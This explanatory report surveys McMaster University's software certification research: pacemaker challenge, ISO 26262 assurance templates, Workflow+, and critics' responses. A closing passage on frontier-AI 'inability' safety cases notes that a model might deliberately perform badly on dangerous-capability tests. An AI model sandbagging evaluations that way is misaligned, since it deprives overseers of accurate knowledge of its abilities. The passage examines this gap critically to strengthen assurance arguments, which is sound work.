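The consortium's most ambitious project was a challenge it issued at its first meeting. Brian Larson, an engineer at Boston Scientific, persuaded the company to release the requirements, written in ordinary English, for a real pacemaker about ten years old. Entrants were to turn the requirements into a formal specification and build a working pacemaker from it. The consortium would design a product-focused certification process to judge their work. According to Hatcliff and colleagues, the FDA had already said it would take part.

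*The Educational Value of Grand Challenge Problems* (Wassyng, Lawford and Hatcliff, 2013) reports that by 2013 the challenge had attracted more than ten institutions. Larson had worked with students in Minnesota to design a hardware platform, and Lawford had manufactured and sold 50 modified units. Four groups entered a software engineering contest with the problem, and one of them won the prize for the best use of formal methods.

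The pacemaker challenge worked best as teaching material. Wassyng gave a third-year class formal requirements for a single pacing mode, VVI, in which the pacemaker monitors one chamber of the heart and sends a pulse only if no natural beat arrives in time. The students had one term to design, build and test it. The organisers judged the challenge "not focussed enough" as a research project, and it also lacked resources.

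The 2010 charter set June 2011 as the date for completing the challenge and June 2012 for a book about it. The book was still only a plan in February 2014, according to *The Pacemaker Challenge* (Méry, Schätz and Wassyng, 2014), a report on a seminar in Germany with 24 participants. That May, the Software Certification Consortium's *SCC 13 Agenda Requirements with Intent* still proposed discussing how to "implement a certification regime for the challenges". The consortium had not settled how to do the certification part of the challenge almost seven years after the first meeting.

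### From a car standard to a template

McSCert and researchers at Toyota's InfoTechnology Center worked out how to turn ISO 26262 into an assurance case template. ISO 26262 is an established standard for the safety of a car's electrical and electronic systems, including software, and it mostly prescribes steps for developers to follow.

Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues describe eight of their ten principles in *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262*. One, "Flip-It", reverses the order of the standard's steps when they are turned into an argument. Under the standard, engineers analyse hazards and then write a safety concept, a description of how the system will stay safe. In the argument, the claim that the safety concept is sound rests on the claim that the hazard analysis produced the right safety goals, so the later step sits above the earlier one.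 Another principle, "Conjunctive", applies when a claim needs several supporting claims. For example, a hazard's risk level under the standard depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how well a driver could control the hazard. The claim that the level is right therefore needs a supporting claim about each factor.

The paper reports that Flip-It applies to 218 of the standard's 349 core requirements, and Conjunctive to 192 of all 519 requirements considered. These figures measure how much of the standard the principles can translate, but don't show whether the resulting template makes cars safer. The template also contains claims such as "Safety plan exists", which is evidence about process. Wassyng and his colleagues wanted to give that kind of evidence the least weight, but a car maker that has to comply with ISO 26262 can hardly leave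 such claims out.

### How Workflow+ works

McSCert's largest documented car project was a $2 million project with GM Canada that began in 2018, with further funding from the federal research council NSERC and the Ontario Centres of Excellence. McMaster University's *McMaster Engineering researchers awarded funding to advance software safety for next-generation vehicles* (2018) gives the aim as helping GM's engineers decide when they can reuse safety evidence from an earlier vehicle. The project appears to have produced Workflow+ (WF+), a method for modelling development steps, their outputs and the safety argument together. The researchers began with assurance case templates in GSN before developing WF+.

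Annable, Lawford and colleagues (2024) explain the method in *Using Workflow+ to Assure Safety of Automotive Over-the-Air Software Updates*, their slides for the consortium's 2024 meeting. Before development starts, safety experts write a plan, called a metamodel, that sets out the processes engineers will carry out, the data each process uses and produces, and constraints the data must satisfy.

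Suppose a car must start braking within 300 milliseconds of sensing an obstacle, and the plan has engineers list the hazards, write safety requirements and test them. Constraints might include that every hazard has at least one requirement, that a reviewer has approved the list of hazards, and that every test has passed.

As the engineers work, they fill in an "instance" of the plan with the actual hazards, requirements and test results, then check whether the constraints hold. If so, the constraints support claims close to the evidence, such as "every safety requirement passed its tests". These claims combine to support broader ones, up to the claim that the system is safe. The reasoning between evidence and claims follows Stephen Toulmin's style of argument, which is one answer to a question the group had left open in 2015.

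Suppose that the sensor takes 50 milliseconds, the computer 100 and the brakes 120, for a total of 270. A supplier replaces the sensor with one that takes 90, which brings the total to 310. The model links the sensor's data to the timing test, the test to the claim that all requirements passed, and that claim to the claim that the car is safe. An engineer follows these links and sees that the timing test needs repeating, and the new test fails. The requirement for a warning lamp on the dashboard does not depend on the sensor's delay, so the model does not link the two, and the engineer can keep the evidence for the lamp.

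The result depends on the quality of the links. If the link from the sensor to the timing test is missing, the engineer may keep a claim that has become false. If the model links whole documents instead of individual results, the change may flag every test in a report and waste days of work. Annable and colleagues therefore want the data in small pieces.

They also keep details of the product out of the argument where they can. For a product with 40 hazards, they would write one claim that covers each hazard instead of 40 separate claims, and leave the particulars in the hazard analysis. Adding another hazard then changes the evidence but not the structure of the argument. Annable, Lawford and colleagues (2026) develop this into general principles in *Principled Safety Assurance Arguments*, reasoning that unnecessary detail makes arguments harder to understand and reuse.

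Workflow+ is a method built around processes by critics of process-based certification. It records a process to connect it to what it produced, and many of the method's constraints concern the product or its documents. A company could still fill a model with weak constraints, such as requiring only that a review took place.

### Updating cars over the air

Car makers increasingly send software updates to vehicles over the air. A mechanic installing an update can inspect the car first and undo the update if it fails. An over-the-air update has to check the car's condition, confirm that its parts are compatible, and reverse itself if necessary, without skilled help. A failed update could leave the driver stranded somewhere dangerous. Each update also creates another variant of the car, and some of the code may come from suppliers who don't reveal how it works.

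Annable and colleagues propose tracing the effects of each update through a Workflow+ model of the car. If three variants share a braking component, engineers could reuse the part of the argument about that component and redo only what the update affects in each variant. This was still a plan in May 2024. The method could not yet manage families of products, group small pieces of data by the physical component they belong to, or generate enough of the argument automatically to keep up with frequent updates.

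Workflow+ also did not specify what an overall safety argument should contain. The team was considering the "Overarching Properties", a scheme developed for aviation. Its three properties are that the specification captures what people want, that the system meets the specification, and that anything extra in the system is harmless. These overlap heavily with claims G2 and G3 in the 2015 template.

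The evidence that Workflow+ helps in practice is thin. Annable, Askarpour and colleagues say in their 2020 tutorial, *Assurance of Complex Software-Intensive Systems using WF+*, that their industrial partners found it could model improvised safety processes systematically and made changes easier to trace, but they give no figures. McSCert describes the benefit to GM mostly in the future tense. None of these accounts reports a trial that measured how many affected claims the method finds or misses, or how much time it saves.

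In a smaller project that went further into production, a graduate student used tabular expressions to simplify the logic that switches a car's software between modes. According to McSCert, a large manufacturer, which it does not name, put the method into its production code and asked the student to apply it to more models.

### Students and machine learning

By McSCert's count, the GM project trained 25 students, postdoctoral fellows and research engineers, five of whom GM hired. Nicholas Annable, lead author on much of the Workflow+ work, completed a master's degree at McMaster in 2020 and went on to a PhD there on safety assurance. McSCert's staff page also lists Spencer Deevy, a research engineer with a McMaster master's degree, who is writing a PhD on assuring safety-critical systems that rely heavily on AI. Neither Deevy nor Wassyng appears to have published a paper on machine learning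 between 2024 and 2026.

The centre's most relevant recent work is a master's thesis by Arthur Faron, who led the automated-driving group on McMaster's team in a student car competition. The car used AI to perceive its surroundings but lacked the safeguards a safety-critical system would need, because these were outside the competition's scope. In *Safety Enhancement of AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicle Architectures via Assurance Case Design Analysis* (2026), Faron wrote an assurance case for the car to find where it might fail, then proposed a new design and wrote a second assurance case for it.

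The new design adds a layer of conventional, deterministic algorithms that analyse the same sensor data as the AI. If the two disagree, the added layer overrides the commands to the car. Faron presents the work as evidence that engineers can make existing AI systems tolerate faults, and that assurance cases are useful while a design is still changing. The approach resembles Darlington's separation of shutdown from control, but the separation is less complete in Faron's car because both layers depend on the same sensors, so a faulty sensor could cause errors in both.

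## How have other safety specialists taken up or disputed these ideas?

The clearest outside credit to the McMaster group comes from John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI, which developed the PVS proof assistant used in the Darlington redesign. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) describes an "aggressive proposal" he first heard from Wassyng, that regulators should discourage companies from writing assurance cases from scratch and encourage them to fill in standardised templates. Rushby is "sympathetic" because people who write a one-off case struggle to avoid confirmation bias and rarely get a really effective review, whereas a committee could debate a shared template as committees already debate standards.

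This influence is documented, but only on one point. Rushby cites no paper for the idea, so he probably heard it in conversation. Wassyng gave a talk on templates at a workshop in July 2015, the month of Rushby's report, and SRI hosts the slides. The McMaster group wanted templates mainly so that companies and regulators would agree on the evidence in advance, whereas Rushby valued the scrutiny a committee would give.

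Rushby also cites the group's 2011 paper *Software Certification: Is There a Case Against Safety Cases?*, alongside Leveson's work, on the danger of confirmation bias.

Rushby and McSCert favour different forms of reasoning for assurance cases. Rushby calls Toulmin's influence on assurance cases "unfortunate". In logic, anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument must accept its conclusion, whatever the subject. Toulmin gave up this separation of reasoning from subject matter to deal with disputes in fields such as ethics, where people may not agree on the premises. McSCert later chose Toulmin's style for Workflow+. Their positions are closer than this suggests, because Rushby applies strict logic only to the steps between claims, and accepts that in the steps from evidence to claims people have to weigh the evidence and can seldom be certain.

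The other substantial response comes from the University of York, where Kelly developed GSN. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins list the 2011 paper's call for stronger review and inspection among the known criticisms of safety cases. They also treat its preference for detailed standards for each field as a "rival theory" of how to spend money on safety, and say researchers should test it against safety cases. By 2015, however, the McMaster group had proposed templates that were both a standard and an assurance case, so this contrast no longer described its position.

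Neither Rushby nor Habli and colleagues answer the group's objections point by point.

### The same demand from a former opponent

In 2010, when the McMaster group was attacking safety cases, Bloomfield defended them against prescriptive rules. But in *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) called for much the same change that the group wanted. They complained that many steps in assurance cases are inductive, meaning that the smaller claims make the larger one likely but don't guarantee it. They wanted steps to be deductive wherever possible, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are.

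In the garage door example, an engineer would add the missing condition about distance as a "side claim", with its own evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that if the engineer has no evidence yet, the software used to draw the case should insert a placeholder to show that something is missing.

They also want general arguments, such as those about what makes a test campaign sound, written separately so that experts can review them once and companies can reuse them. These arguments resemble McMaster's templates, but each covers a method of checking instead of a class of products.

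For evidence, they ask how likely the same result would be if the claim were false. One measure they recommend, where *e* is the evidence and *c* the claim, is:

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Suppose a static analysis tool gives a clean report on 90% of programs without runtime errors and on 10% of programs with them. A clean report then scores (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. If the tool instead passes 80% of the faulty programs, the score falls to about 0.06, and a clean report is almost worthless. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements such as "low" or "high" to numbers. Even so, the question would help anyone writing acceptance criteria for a template to avoid criteria that most bad products could meet.

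Bloomfield and Rushby also address a question the McMaster group left open, which is how much confidence to place in the main claim. If every step is deductive and the claims at the bottom are independent, the confidence in each can be multiplied to give the confidence in the whole case. Ten claims held with 95% confidence give about 60%. A more cautious calculation adds up the doubts and gives 50%. Independence is doubtful in practice, since several claims may rest on the same mistaken requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby also report that two NASA researchers, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, examined 12 earlier methods of calculating confidence and found that all could give implausible results. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) broaden their approach to assess confidence from four perspectives, including logical soundness.

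The 2020 manifesto cites no McMaster paper, and it credits its standard types of argument step to earlier work at Adelard. The resemblance therefore doesn't establish influence, though the manifesto may not be completely independent, since Rushby had known of Wassyng's templates for at least five years. The two groups still meet, and Bloomfield (2025) presented *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* at that year's Software Certification Consortium meeting.

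### Would more rigour catch the mistakes that matter?

Graydon doubts that formal arguments are worth the effort. For *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon searched four digital libraries and found twenty papers that proposed making safety or security arguments formal in some way. Six claimed or implied that checking an argument by machine would justify more confidence in it. None offered substantial evidence, and only Rushby openly said that the benefit was a hypothesis that needed testing.

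Graydon then looked at the mistakes people actually make. William Greenwell and colleagues had reviewed three real safety arguments and found 45 errors of seven kinds. The most common were reasons that didn't fit the claim (16 cases) and ambiguous language (10). None of the seven kinds was strictly formal, that is, visible from the argument's structure alone.

A computer can miss such errors. Graydon gives it three premises: that banks are next to rivers, that the Desert Bank is a bank, and that whatever is true of banks in this respect is true of the Desert Bank. The computer then proves that the Desert Bank is next to a river, because the logic is valid even though the word "bank" has changed its meaning.

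Graydon cites no McMaster paper, and the objection only partly applies to the group. Graydon distinguishes between formal rules for drawing a diagram, the use of symbols instead of words, and the use of deduction. An engineer can fill in the reasoning box in McMaster's template with ordinary English, so the box requires none of these. A reader might also notice many of the errors Greenwell found if the author had to write out the reasoning. The findings are stronger evidence against relying on a proof checker than against asking for an explanation.

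Graydon's worry about readability does apply, because managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors all have to read these arguments, and many have never studied formal logic. The group can point to Darlington, where nuclear engineers could read the tables, and Annable and colleagues now aim for arguments that are understandable as well as sound. But nobody in this dispute has measured how well readers understand formal and informal arguments. Graydon proposes giving volunteers formal and informal versions of the same argument and comparing their speed and comprehension.

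SRI International has since made formalising less laborious. Its tools for Assurance 2.0 can use a language model to translate claims into logic, then check whether they are consistent. But if the translation did not distinguish the two meanings of "bank", the logic would still have Graydon's problem.

Graydon also disagrees with Bloomfield and Rushby about what deduction achieves. Engineers often argue that all hazards are under control because they looked for hazards properly and dealt with each one they found. An undiscovered hazard would make that conclusion false. Adding the claim that they found every hazard makes the step deductive, but Graydon objects that this "would merely relocate the unavoidable induction". Bloomfield and Rushby want to relocate it, because the doubt is then about a stated claim that a reviewer can challenge. Graydon is right that this makes the argument no more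 certain, but it does let a regulator demand evidence for what would otherwise be an unwritten assumption.

In the talk *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain*, Holloway (2015) warned the Software Certification Consortium of the "grave dangers" of emphasising evidence over argument. A regulator who adopted McMaster's ranking of evidence without its reasoning boxes would face these dangers.

### York's remedy: challenge the case while writing it

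Hawkins, one of the York critics, argues in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that existing notations are good enough and that engineers should improve how they use them. He proposes a six-stage method. Developers build one level of the argument, look for ways it could be wrong, decide how to respond, and make the changes before going on to the next level. Independent reviewers then examine the case, and the developers keep it up to date while the product is in use.

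Hawkins demonstrates this on an insulin pump whose hazard list contains low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The developers look for challenges and learn from experience with earlier pumps that some patients are allergic to the materials. They add this hazard to the list and a new claim to the argument. Other hazards may still be missing, so they also argue that their search was thorough and set up a way for users to report new ones. Another challenge, that users might modify the pump, fails because tests show that the pump is tamper-proof.

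The McMaster group moved hazards further down its template, partly because nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete. Hawkins keeps hazards at the top and tries to find any that the list has missed.

Hawkins and the McMaster researchers nearly agree on process evidence. Hawkins allows only claims about the system in the main argument and puts evidence about methods and staff in separate "confidence arguments". This is close to the McMaster distinction between direct and indirect evidence, though Hawkins cites no McMaster paper. The slides *5 Criteria for Credibility* go further, dismissing process arguments as "delegation" with "minimal credibility" and recommending that engineers structure the case around the product.

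So far Hawkins has shown the method only on this simplified pump. It has not yet been tried on complete systems, or by developers who had no part in designing it.

### Thin evidence on every side

Habli and colleagues find little evidence that safety cases work, and they call reports from large projects "little more than detailed anecdotes". A NASA-sponsored review of the question relied on published literature and on interviews in which people described their own practice. Companies seldom release their safety cases, and no company is likely to pay to assure the same product twice so that researchers can compare the results.

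The evidence for prescriptive standards is not much stronger. Graydon and Holloway write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even what "working" would mean.

Aviation, which relies on standards, has the best safety record. Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) reports that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. This is awkward for the McMaster group's view that process standards reveal little about a particular product. But Rushby partly credits the industry's safety culture, careful accident investigation and slow pace of change. Passenger aircraft are also similar enough for one standard to suit them all, whereas medical devices vary far more. That variety favours the group's idea of a separate standard for each class of device. The aviation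 record also covers only whether software meets its requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software largely did what its designers had specified, but the specification was dangerous.

Rushby's paper also shows why a standard should give the reasons for its rules. For the most critical software, the aviation standard requires tests that exercise the code's branches in a particular way. The obvious purpose is thorough testing. Because developers must derive these tests from the software's requirements, the rule also forces them to write detailed requirements and exposes code that no test can reach. A company that replaced the tests with another technique might keep the first benefit and lose the other two without noticing.

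In 2013 Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and John McDermid compared assurance cases with prescriptive guidelines by working out how each would be used to assure the software of an aircraft's wheel brakes. They concluded that the approaches complement each other, and that even when a company follows a standard, a written argument helps to explain why the evidence is enough. Their comparison was a worked example by specialists in assurance cases, so it can't show which approach would have led to safer brakes.

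Habli and colleagues later outlined a study that could. It would compare a GSN safety case, a detailed list of hazards and the usual aviation documents, first by how well engineers understood the ways their software could cause harm, then by safety incidents over five years. They suggest that a more rigorous argument would make little difference for conventional wheel brakes but would reduce incidents for software that taxis an aircraft without a pilot. They add that too much formality might make it harder for people to communicate. Nobody has run the study, which they admit would be expensive.

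If their guess is right, a rigorous argument would add least for the products that suit McMaster's templates, because a template needs a class of similar, well-understood products. The templates might still save regulators time and make cases easier to compare, but neither benefit would in itself make products safer.

### No template has become a standard

No regulator or standards body, including the FDA, appears to have adopted a product-specific template as its standard. Standards bodies have instead published general documents. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, an American body, issued guidance on assurance cases for medical devices in 2019, and the international specification ISO/TS 81001-2-1:2025 covers assurance cases for the safety and security of health software. A pump maker can learn from such documents how to write a case, but a template would also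 specify the claims and the evidence.

### When nobody can write the specification

McMaster's approach depends on someone being able to state what the software should do, and developers often use machine learning because nobody can. The trip function in the first section needed a three-row table, but no engineer can list every arrangement of pixels that shows a pedestrian, so there is no complete requirement to compare the program with.

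York's method for such software is AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, which Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021. Its six stages cover the component's role in the larger system, its safety requirements, data, training, testing and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of a safety argument. For a pedestrian detector, the developers might specify how far away it must detect people and how many it may miss. They would then say what the data must include, such as night scenes, rain and people in wheelchairs, and test the detector on images not used in training.

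Acceptance criteria also work well in this setting. If the criterion is 3,000 test images in a row without a miss, a detector that misses one pedestrian in a thousand would pass only about 5% of the time. The wording of the criterion matters. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a criterion that requires only that a system "passed" a certain number of tests. Almost any system will eventually meet it, because it can fail other tests along the way.

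McMaster's demand for complete requirements does not carry over to machine learning. AMLAS replaces part of the missing specification with requirements on the data, but listing every condition the data should include is as hard as listing every hazard. The calculation above also assumes that the test images resemble what the car will meet on the road.

Researchers have also proposed safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. One common type is the "inability" argument that a model is safe because it can't do a certain dangerous thing. SRI International's list of Assurance 2.0 applications includes an inability case based on Google DeepMind's 2024 study of dangerous capabilities in language models.

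Such an argument needs the step that Wassyng and his colleagues found missing from many assurance cases. A model that fails every test of a dangerous skill may still have the skill, if the testers didn't try hard enough to bring it out or the model deliberately did badly. The argument has to include reasons to believe that neither happened, and that nobody will later add the skill through further training or better tools.

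In 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute published a template for an inability argument, which argues that an AI model lacks the ability to cause harm through cyberattacks. McMaster's proposal also uses the word "template", but that isn't enough to show that it influenced the Institute. McMaster's kind of template would also be hard to write for general-purpose AI models, because it begins with the claim that a product does what its designers intended in its intended environment. People use these models for tasks that their developers never considered, whereas an insulin pump has one job.
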